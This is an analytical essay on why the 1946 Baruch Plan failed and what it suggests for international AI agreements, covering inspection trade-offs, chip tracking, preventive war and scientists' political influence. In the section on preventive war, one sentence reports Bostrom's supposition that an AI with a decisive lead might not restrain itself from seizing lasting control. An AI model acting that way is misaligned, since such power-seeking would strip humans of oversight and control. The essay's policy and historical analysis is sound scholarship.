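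Somebody also had to decide when a stage was complete. In the version before the UN commission in December 1946, the treaty would list the steps and the commission would judge when each was accomplished, according to a press report on Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Besides its own vote there, the Soviet Union could count only on Poland's. Cohen and Pasvolsky's rule that stages could overlap would have stopped one disputed stage from blocking everything after it. It would also have removed the assurance that neither side had to give anything up before the other had delivered.

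An agreement on AI would face the same difficulty. Suppose the leading country registered its chips, then let foreign inspectors into its data centres, then shared its training methods, and finally stopped training its largest models and deleted their weights. If its rival cheated, it could stop reporting its chips, but it couldn't take back the training methods it had shared. The last step would also be hard to confirm, because a government could secretly keep a copy of the weights on a few disks, which are easier to hide than a bomb.

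### How much inspection a state can afford

Rivals can both want an agreement and still find no acceptable way to check compliance. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with a transparency–security trade-off, in which inspection open enough to reassure one side may expose the other to attack. They test the idea on Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, arms competition between the world wars, and the Cold War.

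An agreement is possible only if the least access that would reveal cheating is no greater than the most access a state can allow without endangering itself. If detecting a secret bomb programme requires searching the whole country, and such a search would show a rival what to target, then no level of inspection will satisfy both sides. They may go on arming even if each would prefer that both stop.

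This describes the Soviet position in 1946 fairly well. Surveyors looking for uranium would have travelled through the Soviet interior and learned where its industry was, at a time when only the United States could drop an atomic bomb on it. The consultants hoped that geology would limit the surveyors to certain regions and that those regions would shrink as the search went on. But they insisted on the right to resurvey any region if new knowledge required it. The Americans had something to lose too, since a foreign inspector at Oak Ridge might go home knowing how to build a separation plant.

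Technology can change both quantities. Summerscales credits satellites, earthquake sensors and air sampling with easing the deadlock over Soviet inspections, because they let the superpowers monitor nuclear activity from a distance. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has without revealing how the missiles work. This probably helps explain why the first treaties limiting long-range missiles came after both countries had such satellites. The trade-off doesn't fully explain what happened in 1946, though. According to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Stalin and Molotov did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

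### Telling civil from military uses

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain in *Dual Use Deception* why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. They look at how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. They don't treat dual use itself as the obstacle, because nearly every military technology has some civilian use.

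If the two versions look alike, inspectors need more access to detect cheating, which raises *d*. If the technology is deeply integrated, a visit to check one thing reveals many others, which lowers *s*. The hardest case combines both, and War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* gives biotechnology as an example. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the building around it may contain valuable commercial processes unrelated to weapons. The article adds that disputes over commercial secrecy, biodefence and export controls also helped defeat an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention.

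In 1946, military and civilian nuclear technology were hard to tell apart because the same reactor could serve either purpose. But there were only a few reactors, and hardly anyone outside the weapons programme depended on them. The consultants behind the Acheson–Lilienthal scheme couldn't make a military reactor look different from a civilian one, so they proposed a rule that applied whatever the purpose. They could propose banning national uranium mining because few other industries depended on the mines.

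War on the Rocks places large AI training clusters between biotechnology and easier cases, because thousands of advanced chips in one place are physical objects that outsiders can look for. Outsiders can often tell that a large data centre exists from its buildings and power supply. It is much harder to tell what the data centre is computing, because the same chips can train a model for designing pathogens one week and one for translating documents the next, with no change that a visitor could see.

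AI is also far more integrated into other activities than atomic energy was. One data centre may serve banks, hospitals and an army, and an inspector who could read everything on its machines would see all their business. The inspector might also see the weights of the owner's best models, which would be valuable to a rival and, unlike plutonium, could be copied. But states have less reason to hide where their data centres are, since satellites can already see most of the large ones. AI inspection therefore threatens the secrecy of what is inside a site more than the secrecy of its location.

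Researchers have looked for ways to check a computation without seeing all of it. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are processing. The developer would keep records of each training run and use them to prove to inspectors how it had produced those weights. Inspectors would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could train a model on chips the inspectors didn't know about. If this worked, it would lower *d* without requiring the developer to publish its model. But it needs hardware and software that both sides trust, and each would worry that the other had tampered with them.

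### What AI researchers borrowed

Several AI proposals rely on the consultants' idea that an activity can be a violation in itself. If governments make unregistered training runs above a compute threshold illegal, they don't have to prove what the model was for. The proposal closest to the Atomic Development Authority is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), in which a consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, while everyone else could still build narrower systems. The paper leaves aside whether governments would agree to this.

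Dangerous work is much harder to separate from safe work in AI. The consultants could define dangerous work by its materials, which only a few sites handled. A FLOP threshold is the obvious substitute, but better algorithms would keep making it out of date. The consultants expected the line to move and gave the Authority the job of moving it. An AI agency would have to move it much more often, usually to bring in more companies.

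Summerscales also highlights their idea that the controlling agency must be at the forefront of the technology to recognise a threat. This is a strong argument for government bodies doing their own AI research instead of relying on what companies tell them. Dario Amodei's September 2026 proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies partly follows the same reasoning, because people who work beside the developers should notice more than occasional visitors. But the Authority would have owned the fuel, and its engineers would have known more than the operators they visited. Evaluators inside a company will depend on it for access and much of what they know.

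O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" combines a promise to share AI's benefits with a threat to withhold chips, much as the Authority would have supplied reactor fuel to states that accepted its conditions. The consultants wanted to offer benefits partly to attract good staff, a reason that AI proposals mention less often. An AI agency that only imposed restrictions might have the trouble recruiting that the consultants foresaw, made worse by the salaries that AI companies pay.

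Spreading plants among countries would work badly as a model for AI data centres. A state that seized a uranium plant would have needed about a year to turn its output into a bomb, which gave others time to respond. If a state seized an international data centre, it could use the chips at once, and it would also have the model if the weights were stored there. Sharing out data centres might still prevent one country from having all the computing power, but other countries would get almost no warning of a seizure.

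Fewer of the early researchers wanted a prohibition like Gromyko's. The idea returned in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. The statement didn't include a way to verify compliance. The drafters at the UN in December 1946 would have considered a ban necessary but would also have wanted inspections of the data centres.

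## Why the Baruch Plan failed

Bernard Baruch presented the American plan in June 1946, and by early 1947 it was "a dead letter", according to OSTI's *International Control*, part of a US government history of the Manhattan Project. Historians have variously blamed Stalin, Baruch, Truman, the beginning of the Cold War and plain incompetence. The cause matters to people who want an agreement on AI, because a better proposal could have corrected Baruch's mistakes but could not have reversed a decision by Stalin to build his own bomb.

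### The negotiations

The UN Atomic Energy Commission had twelve members: the eleven countries then on the Security Council, and Canada. When Gromyko answered Baruch's speech with a proposal to ban atomic weapons, Baruch's team didn't want to reject it openly so early, so they told reporters anonymously that the United States couldn't accept it.

In July the Americans explained their proposals in three memoranda. They also exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll, the first 17 days after Baruch's speech. Wu thinks the tests may have made Soviet officials doubt American promises to give up the weapon. Later that month Gromyko said the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts".

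The commission then asked its scientists whether control was technically possible. They reported in the autumn that they had found no scientific reason to think it was impossible. The Soviet member called their conclusions "hypothetical and conditional" because he considered the information incomplete. Most of the information came from two American documents, the Smyth Report and the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

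Soviet officials also worried about how their position looked. In October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising their delegation, complained to Molotov and to Lavrentii Beria, who oversaw the Soviet bomb project, that the delegation seemed to oppose verification altogether. Stalin soon told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. In November he let Molotov add permanent inspection bodies to the Soviet proposals, but only within the Security Council's system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The historian David Holloway describes the Soviet cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

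Baruch wanted a yes-or-no vote before the end of the year. When most of the commission opposed an immediate vote, he made what Time's *The Inflexibles* called his first concession after months of inflexible diplomacy. On 20 December he accepted a Canadian compromise that approved the plan in principle and let a committee adjust the wording. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for U.S. Atomic Control Approved* (1946), ten countries voted for it, Poland abstained, and Gromyko withdrew from the discussion.

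Historians usually cite the vote of 30 December, when the commission considered its full report. A cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), lists Gromyko's three objections: the report did not place the control system inside the Security Council, its rules on the veto amounted to revising the UN Charter, and a ban on the weapons had to come first. The Australians replied that he was asking everyone to throw away six months' work. They suggested that the Soviet Union and Poland abstain and say which passages they disliked. Both abstained, and ten countries voted in favour.

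Zaidi and Dafoe mistakenly place this vote in the Security Council. The cable and Kihss's newspaper report, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (1946), both place it in the Atomic Energy Commission. Twelve countries took part, so the vote could not have been in the council, which had only eleven members. No country had a veto in the commission, so the abstentions could not block the report, but they were a sign that a veto would follow.

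The Security Council sent the report back to the commission in March 1947. The Soviet Union did not use its veto until the summer of 1948, when it blocked a resolution approving all the commission's reports. In that year's debate, according to a United Nations record, its delegation argued that the commission's task had included a ban on atomic weapons as part of general disarmament. The General Assembly approved the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but its approval was not binding.

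### Stalin's commitment to a bomb

Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. On 25 December 1946, five days before the commission's final vote, Kurchatov's team started the first Soviet nuclear reactor in Moscow. Stalin followed the UN talks closely and corrected Molotov's drafts, but Holloway notes that he also wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its nuclear monopoly, and a coherent alternative to Baruch's plan helped him do that.

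Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. That recollection conveniently clears the negotiators of blame, but it fits what Stalin did. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko add in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008) that Stalin did not seem to fear an arms race much. He expected to catch up with the Americans or make up the difference with his army, so he would have seen little to gain from a plan to prevent an arms race.

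A state that starts a bomb programme can still give it up. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them around 1990, when its leaders felt safer than before. In 1946, by contrast, Stalin was watching a former ally, the United States, test atomic bombs.

If Stalin's decision was the main cause, an offer has to reach the trailing state before it commits to catching up. That is discouraging for AI, because the American and Chinese governments have already committed to developing it. But an AI agreement could ask for less than the Baruch Plan, which required Stalin to give up nuclear weapons entirely. A limit on the most dangerous AI systems would leave China free to develop and use most kinds of AI.

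### Baruch's changes to the plan

Some Americans thought Baruch had spoiled a better offer by insisting on punishments that no country could veto. Dean Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, then secretary of commerce, argued that the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided. Baruch told the American public so often that removing the veto was vital that he left himself little room to compromise.

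Baruch wanted penalties because he thought the Acheson–Lilienthal scheme gave only three months to a year of warning of a bomb and no means of acting on it. Wu suggests that Baruch also had a more personal motive. Baruch had first hoped to negotiate the abolition of all weapons, and when Secretary of State Byrnes refused, he may have compensated by making atomic control as strict as possible. Among military leaders, Eisenhower and Nimitz doubted that sanctions would work or that other countries would accept them, while Carl Spaatz of the air force favoured them.

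The United States had supported the veto during the UN Charter negotiations a year earlier, partly because Congress would not have let other countries send American troops to war. The Soviet delegation could therefore present Baruch's demand as an attack on a settlement both governments had just accepted.

In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed that the control body might take some decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Bernhard Bechhoefer, a former State Department official, thought the Americans should have asked which cases. Wu blames Baruch for missing the chance, but by her own account he had resigned after the December 1946 vote, so if this was a chance, his successors missed it.

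Baruch's changes gave the Soviet Union an easier and more respectable reason to refuse, but his critics had no evidence that Stalin would have accepted the original version. That version, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, already included international ownership and the rule that the Americans would keep their bombs until late in the process. In its first detailed attack on the plan, the Soviet party newspaper *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs during most of the transition.

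For AI, this explanation suggests leaving automatic punishment out of a first agreement if members could respond to violations without it. For example, countries that make advanced chips could stop supplying a violator without asking anyone's permission.

### American reluctance

Baruch called the atomic bomb the "winning weapon", a phrase Gregg Herken took as the title of his book *The Winning Weapon*. American leaders thought their monopoly would last and gave them influence over the Soviet Union. In July 1946 Truman wrote to Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm against it. Historians now believe that Baruch was only weakly committed to international control, if at all. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he and his associates preferred no agreement to one that required further concessions.

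The United States had also come to depend on the bomb. By April 1946 its army had discharged nearly seven million people, while the Soviet Union kept large forces in Europe. Bechhoefer thought that by January 1947 Soviet acceptance of the plan would have left the United States "naked".

But if the Americans wanted only propaganda, they took a risk, because Stalin might have said yes. They would then have had to explain to the nine other governments that voted for their plan why they no longer wanted it. Because he refused, nobody found out whether Truman would have handed over the bombs or whether two-thirds of the Senate would have approved the treaty.

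A leading AI company or government could likewise take credit for offering limits that it expects a rival to refuse. One test of its sincerity is what it would give up before the rival does. Under the 1946 plan, the United States would have given up some scientific information first.

### Mistrust and the balance of votes

The United States and the Soviet Union quarrelled over Poland, Romania, Germany, Iran and Turkey while negotiating about the bomb. News of a Soviet spy ring in February 1946 reduced American support for cooperation, although historians disagree about how much spying affected policy. Skobeltsyn expected any international control body to be "in reality, probably… American", and the General Assembly's vote of 40 to 6 suggests he was right to worry.

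Inspection posed a severe trade-off between transparency and security. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a monitoring scheme that would have given Washington enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. Joseph Lieberman, later a US senator, speculated in a 1970 history that Stalin might have accepted inspectors if the Americans had recognised his control of Eastern Europe. Wu points out that nobody can prove or disprove this.

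On this reading, better drafting would not have helped much, and negotiators should first improve relations or find less intrusive ways to inspect. The votes also matter for AI, because China would have good reason to distrust an agency in which the United States and its chipmaking allies had a reliable majority.

### Muddled policymaking

In April 1945 Stimson explained to Truman the problem of controlling atomic weapons, but officials did little serious work on it until after Hiroshima. When he proposed a direct approach to the Soviet Union that September, some of the cabinet thought he wanted to give Stalin the bomb. Vannevar Bush complained that he had never taken part in anything "so completely unorganized".

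Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress trusted him. Most of Baruch's advisers were bankers, and the experts behind the Acheson–Lilienthal Report declined to keep working under him. American officials also didn't know how strong their position was. A military war plan from January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but the country had about seven at the end of that year. Truman was visibly shocked when he learned in 1947 how few there were.

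Michael Gordin's *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) examines how poor information shaped the end of the American nuclear monopoly. Groves predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, and secrecy protected his forecast from challenge. The forecast let officials believe they could wait for better terms.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer and better-informed policymaking would have produced an agreement. They are probably right, because Stalin decided Soviet atomic policy himself, and better policymaking in Washington would not have changed his mind. Preparation is still worth the small effort, because a government that had studied AI verification in advance could act quickly if a rival ever became willing to talk.

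### Whether failure was overdetermined

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was overdetermined. They then list changes to history that might have allowed success, all of them drastic:

| Change | Obstacle it might have removed | Obstacles left |
|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union accepts a junior role, perhaps after Stalin's death in 1945 | Soviet insistence on a bomb | American reluctance, the order of the steps |
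| Fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia | Much of the mistrust | The Soviet programme, inspection |
| Equal conventional and nuclear strength | Unequal sacrifices | Inspection, and a second arsenal to give up |
| Leaders who worry far more about an arms race | Complacency | Fear of cheating |
| A successful American strike or threat | The Soviet programme | The lack of any voluntary agreement |

If several causes were each enough to defeat the plan, removing one of them would not have saved it. Each of the listed changes could therefore have saved the plan only by removing several obstacles at once. Stalin's death might have done so, since he both opposed foreign inspectors and wanted a bomb. A successful strike would have replaced the plan rather than saving it.

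Later history is a partial test of whether equal strength makes agreement possible. By the early 1970s the superpowers were roughly equal, and this allowed them to agree to limit their missiles. That was a much smaller bargain than the Baruch Plan, because neither offered to put its nuclear industry under international ownership.

"Overdetermined" therefore seems slightly too strong. Stalin's commitment to building a bomb was probably enough to defeat the plan alone. American reluctance may have been enough too, but his refusal kept it from being tested. Baruch's changes and the muddle in Washington probably weren't enough on their own. Someone applying the case to AI should look first for a rival that has decided it can't do without what the agreement would ban.

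### How a radical plan became official policy

Zaidi and Dafoe's first lesson, that radical proposals can become official policy, holds even though the plan failed. They think the plan became official policy because of fear of the bomb, the sense of crisis after the war, American influence over new international institutions, and the prestige of the atomic scientists.

Support for international control was widespread but weak. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought other countries would soon build one anyway. In October only 17% favoured control through the Security Council, while 67% liked the idea of the great powers agreeing never to use the bomb. By the middle of 1947 even Oppenheimer wanted the United States to withdraw from the talks.

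Zaidi and Dafoe also suggest approaching officials who are about to leave office, since they may be freer to back idealistic policies. Stimson is a fair example, since he made his proposal just before he retired. Their other example, Byrnes, is doubtful. They say he was demoted in December 1945, but he remained secretary of state until January 1947.

AI has no equivalent of the Baruch Plan yet. The American and Chinese governments have agreed to hold a dialogue, but neither has offered to put its most advanced systems under an international body.

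### Preventive war

While diplomats discussed control, generals including Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay wanted to stop the Soviet bomb by force. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot wanted to give Moscow a choice between accepting the Baruch Plan and losing its atomic plants to American bombs. The political theorist James Burnham preferred to try subversion first and use air strikes if that failed.

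In 1946, Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to lead a federation of states and press the Soviet Union to join, even at the risk of war. He expected the threat of war to be enough. Someone who heard him speak in 1948 remembered him calling for a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. Russell later denied having supported preventive war, then admitted in a 1959 BBC interview that he had.

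Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union. The public was tired of war, and many officials believed they had plenty of time. The country had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 a year later, and its planners didn't know where to drop them. The Soviet army could also have occupied much of Europe in response. Overconfidence about how long the monopoly would last made American negotiators stubborn, but it also made war seem unnecessary.

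They add that Truman briefly considered a preventive strike in 1953, after the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test, but he left office on 20 January that year and the test took place on 12 August. They may have confused him with Eisenhower, who asked his secretary of state that September whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. Truman publicly called preventive war a weapon of dictators in September 1950. In January 1952 he wrote a private note imagining an ultimatum to Moscow, but he never sent one.

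The error matters because Zaidi and Dafoe use the episode to suggest that Truman might have considered a strike before 1949 if he had had better intelligence, and the remaining evidence for that is thin.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom saw the threat of a first strike and the Baruch Plan as two ways the United States might have turned a temporary lead into lasting control of nuclear weapons, the first brutal and the second more benign. He thought the benign way might have had a chance, and attributed Stalin's refusal to a fear of being outvoted. This explanation is partly right, but it leaves out the Soviet bomb programme. Bostrom also suspected that an AI with a similar lead might not hold back as the United States did, because it might not face the doubts, costs and internal disagreements that human leaders do.

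*Superintelligence Strategy*, the 2025 paper that proposed tracking AI chips, revives part of this debate. It argues that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI, with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on data centres, and that this threat could deter such attempts. Satellites can see large data centres, so an attacker could find its targets more easily than American planners could in 1947. But the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons then, while an attack on American or Chinese data centres today would risk nuclear war.

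### Readings in 2025 and 2026

Recent writers tend to take narrower lessons from the failure. Hatz defends studying such failures to learn what won't work, and Summerscales stresses the deadlock over inspection. The emphasis on inspection fits the missile treaties of the 1970s better than the Baruch Plan, because satellite monitoring would not have weakened Stalin's desire for a bomb.

A campaign group called the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI wants states to write an AI treaty at a constituent assembly, so that no single country can veto the result. But a country could still refuse to join, and the Soviet Union objected in 1946 to the prospect of being outvoted in this way.

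## The influence of scientists on nuclear policy

Physicists had been pressing for international control for two years before Baruch presented his plan, and one of them, Robert Oppenheimer, drafted much of the report that Baruch revised. Other physicists tried and failed to persuade the government not to drop the bomb on a Japanese city without warning. AI governance researchers disagree about which of these outcomes is typical, and so about what AI researchers could hope to achieve.

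### Experts, lobbies and advisers

*Introduction* (Haas, 1992), which opened a journal issue on epistemic communities, defined them as networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, causal beliefs, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Members need not be natural scientists or come from the same discipline.

A lobby also has shared aims, but Haas expected members of an epistemic community to withdraw from a debate if the evidence undermined their causal beliefs, whereas a lobby would look for another argument. Official advisers hold their posts because a government chose them, and they may disagree about everything.

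Haas thought experts became influential when governments were uncertain. A government facing an unfamiliar technical problem may not know its own interests, so it asks experts, and their answers shape what it wants. Experts keep their influence longer if they get jobs in ministries and international bodies. But Haas accepted that the distribution of power among states limits how far governments follow them.

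### Bohr, Szilard and the Franck Report

Although Niels Bohr held no government post, he met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August. In a memorandum to Roosevelt, quoted in *The atomic bomb* (2017), he argued that no power could be sure of the others' sincerity until someone asked what each would concede.

Churchill angrily rejected Bohr's proposal. Roosevelt told Bohr he agreed with it and expected Churchill to come round, but in September the two leaders signed a secret note at Hyde Park, New York, rejecting it, according to CERN Courier. The note also called for enquiries into Bohr's activities. Zaidi and Dafoe quote Churchill's remark that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens.

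A more persuasive speaker than Bohr would probably have failed too. Britain and the United States had agreed in 1943 not to tell other countries about the project without each other's consent, and Churchill wanted to keep it secret. Secrecy also prevented Bohr from looking for allies. When Einstein suggested contacting leading scientists in other countries, Bohr refused because doing so would break wartime security rules.

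Leo Szilard, who had led the secrecy campaign of 1939, reached the White House through old associates of Truman in Kansas City. Truman's staff sent him to James Byrnes, who would soon be secretary of state. Szilard argued against bombing Japan and proposed that a group of scientists advise the cabinet directly. According to Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021), Byrnes wrote that Szilard's "desire to participate in policymaking" had made a bad impression on him. The Nuclear Museum says Byrnes refused to pass Szilard's memorandum to Truman.

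Yet seven months later Byrnes took to Moscow the plan that Vannevar Bush and State Department officials had written, which suggests that advisers' standing matters. But by then the bomb was public knowledge, so Byrnes had to have some policy on it.

In June 1945 a committee at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by physicist James Franck, wrote the Franck Report. The report recommended demonstrating the bomb without using it in combat, to avoid starting an arms race, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Leo Szilard*. Kimball Smith's *Case study* (1976) links the scientists' change of focus to Germany's approaching defeat, which removed their original reason for building the bomb.

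The report came too late, because on 1 June the government's advisory committee had already recommended using the bomb on Japan without warning. The committee's four scientific advisers, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, replied on 16 June that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. Zaidi and Dafoe call this panel instrumental in determining how the United States would use the bomb. That may overstate the panel's influence, because the advisers endorsed a decision the committee had already reached.

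The scientists were also divided. In July, Compton had 150 of the Chicago scientists polled, and 46% chose a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by a chance to surrender. An official could read that phrase as support for what happened at Hiroshima. Szilard collected 70 signatures for a petition to Truman, but General Groves insisted that it go through official channels, and it probably never reached the president.

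### Civilian control and the hydrogen bomb

After Hiroshima the scientists could speak publicly. Between October and December 1945 about thirty of them went to Washington to lobby, and local groups joined to form what is now the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The scientists agreed that the bomb could not be kept secret for long, that there was no defence against it, and that the world therefore needed international control.

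They first opposed a bill, drafted in the War Department, that would have given military officers a large role in running atomic energy. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence, who had official standing, supported it. The movement won when Congress dropped the bill and, in August 1946, put atomic energy under a civilian commission. According to Palladium, Groves was so angry that he speculated that Szilard had written the new law.

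The scientists' victory was incomplete. The spy scandal of February 1946 caught them unprepared, and the final Act included the restricted-data rules, which allowed the death sentence for leaking secrets with intent to harm the United States.

Oppenheimer had more influence on international control as a consultant than the scientists' movement had from outside. He taught his co-authors on the Acheson–Lilienthal Report the physics they needed and brought many of the movement's ideas into it. Zaidi and Dafoe say his co-authors knew very little about atomic energy, which is unfair to Charles Thomas, a chemist who had run the Manhattan Project's polonium work. Oppenheimer's influence fell sharply once Truman gave the negotiations to Baruch.

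Politicians and diplomats often found the scientists naive. The diplomat George Kennan met members of the movement in 1946 and thought them politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens". Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist". Some of the scientists also became security suspects. A congressional committee denounced the physicist Edward Condon in 1948, and the Justice Department considered prosecuting Szilard for publishing an open letter to Stalin.

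Scientists in official posts could still be overruled. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Three months later Truman ordered the work to go ahead. Other physicists, including Edward Teller and Lawrence, had lobbied for it. The political scientist Robert Gilpin later sorted American scientists into three schools, which FAS's *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* lists as "control", "finite containment" and "infinite containment". The control school wanted international agreement, while the infinite containment school wanted to keep building better weapons.

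### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The best evidence that experts influenced nuclear policy is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile-defence sites each. American strategists and scientists had argued around 1960 that such defences were dangerous. If one side could shoot down missiles, the other would build more to get through. In a crisis, the defended side might also be tempted to strike first, expecting its defences to stop the few missiles the other side had left.

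Adler (1992) argues in *The emergence of cooperation* that an American epistemic community developed the ideas behind nuclear arms control, persuaded its own government of them and spread them to the Soviet Union, and that the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty embodied them. He found that the community consisted of several factions with shared rivals, so experts may not need to agree on everything to influence policy.

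*What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) explains the treaty differently. Nixon wanted missile defences as a bargaining chip, but opposition to the Vietnam War had turned into a revolt against military spending, and in August 1969 the Senate approved funding for the defences by a single vote. The talks then stalled. By late 1970 Nixon needed a success somewhere, and Soviet leaders were most worried about the technically superior American defences. Nixon privately doubted the deal and used the experts' language to sell it afterwards.

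Soviet leaders would have asked for limits on defences whether they had accepted the American theory or simply feared American technology. Multiple warheads are a better test of whether a government believed the theory. They let one missile attack several targets, which makes a first strike more tempting, so a government that believed the theory should have wanted to limit them too. The 1972 agreements did not limit them, and the Nixon administration pointed to its lead in warheads as a reason to accept the agreements. This favours Cameron's account of Nixon's motives.

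Physicists still had some influence on the debate over missile defence. Senate critics attacked the system as technically unworkable as well as expensive, and the technical argument came from physicists such as Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, who had explained in *Scientific American* in 1968 how cheap decoys could defeat it. This gave senators who wanted to resist Nixon because of the Vietnam War a respectable case against this particular weapon. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted until the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

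### Three lessons

Maas relied on Adler's account when he argued in 2019 that organised epistemic communities can catalyse arms control, and McNamara drew the same lesson for AI safety in 2024. Maas's claim is fairly modest, because it implies only that these communities can speed up arms control when the other conditions for it already exist. Cameron's evidence is compatible with that.

Zaidi and Dafoe think experts have significant power to shape policy but need political skill. They advise experts to study the political landscape and find allies. They also suggest that shaping political discussion may be worth more than slightly improving research.

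Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis are much more pessimistic in *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb* (2022). Langosco (2022) reviews the report in *Linkpost* and quotes its conclusion that "in order to reliably affect decision-making, you must yourself be the decision-maker". Langosco accepts a weaker version, that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they work in. One reader replied that Bohr and Szilard had more influence than most scientists and failed because their task was very hard.

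The disagreement comes partly from the choice of cases. Burja and Lerangis examined goals that the scientists mostly failed to reach, while Adler chose a treaty that was signed. A wider set gives a more mixed picture:

| Case | Scientists' position | Had the government made up its mind? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bohr, 1944 | Access to both leaders, no post | Yes | Rejected |
| Franck Report, 1945 | Project employees | Largely | Ignored |
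| Civilian control, 1945–46 | Outside campaigners | No | Won, with strict secrecy |
| Acheson–Lilienthal Report, 1946 | Official consultants | No | Became policy, then Baruch changed it |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Official advisers | Divided | Overruled |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Inside and outside | Divided | Treaty, for mixed reasons |

Official advisers lost the argument over the hydrogen bomb, which supports Burja and Lerangis, since it shows that even close advisers don't make the decisions. But outsiders won civilian control of atomic energy against better-placed scientists. Across the six cases, scientists' success tracked whether the government had already made up its mind more closely than it tracked their closeness to government, as Haas's theory would predict. Six cases can't establish a rule, though, and a government's indecision is easier to see in hindsight.

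Scientists who become decision-makers also face limits. Palladium contrasts Szilard with Vannevar Bush, who won Roosevelt's approval for a new wartime research agency in under ten minutes after lining up support in Washington. Bush kept his authority partly by leaving most questions about the bomb's use to politicians and generals. Even the president could not make Stalin accept international control.

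### AI researchers as a political force

AI researchers can speak more freely than Bohr could, and in 2023 many governments had not yet formed a position on advanced AI. In March, an open letter with more than 30,000 signatures called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but no leading company paused. In May, a one-sentence statement compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that acknowledged possible "catastrophic" harm. Scientists had helped to put the danger on the agenda, but acknowledging it did not require governments or companies to give anything up.

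Unlike the Manhattan Project's scientists, many AI researchers own shares in the companies whose products they warn about. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of their shares. A researcher with such a stake may be slower to support a rule that would hurt the company, and outsiders may suspect that a warning about a powerful product is advertising. Critics are more likely to accuse AI researchers of self-interest than of naivety, the charge made against the atomic scientists.

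OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 showed how much power employees can have. The board, which included the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Sutskever held the sort of position Burja and Lerangis recommend, but he signed the letter too. The employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, which could explain their threat, but so could loyalty and fear for the company's survival.

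Resignations are more credible when people give something up. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to talk freely about the dangers of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox exposed these agreements, OpenAI stopped enforcing them. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter warning that the world was "in peril". Such departures can change a company's rules on secrecy, but they also remove worried people from the places where they could see problems first.

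In September 2024 more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies supported a California bill on AI safety, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then asked academics and policy experts to advise him. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency and whistleblower protection, and that September he signed a milder law with both. As in 1946, experts commissioned by the government had more success than those who petitioned it. The commissioned experts' official role may not have been the main reason, since the milder law was also easier for the industry to accept.

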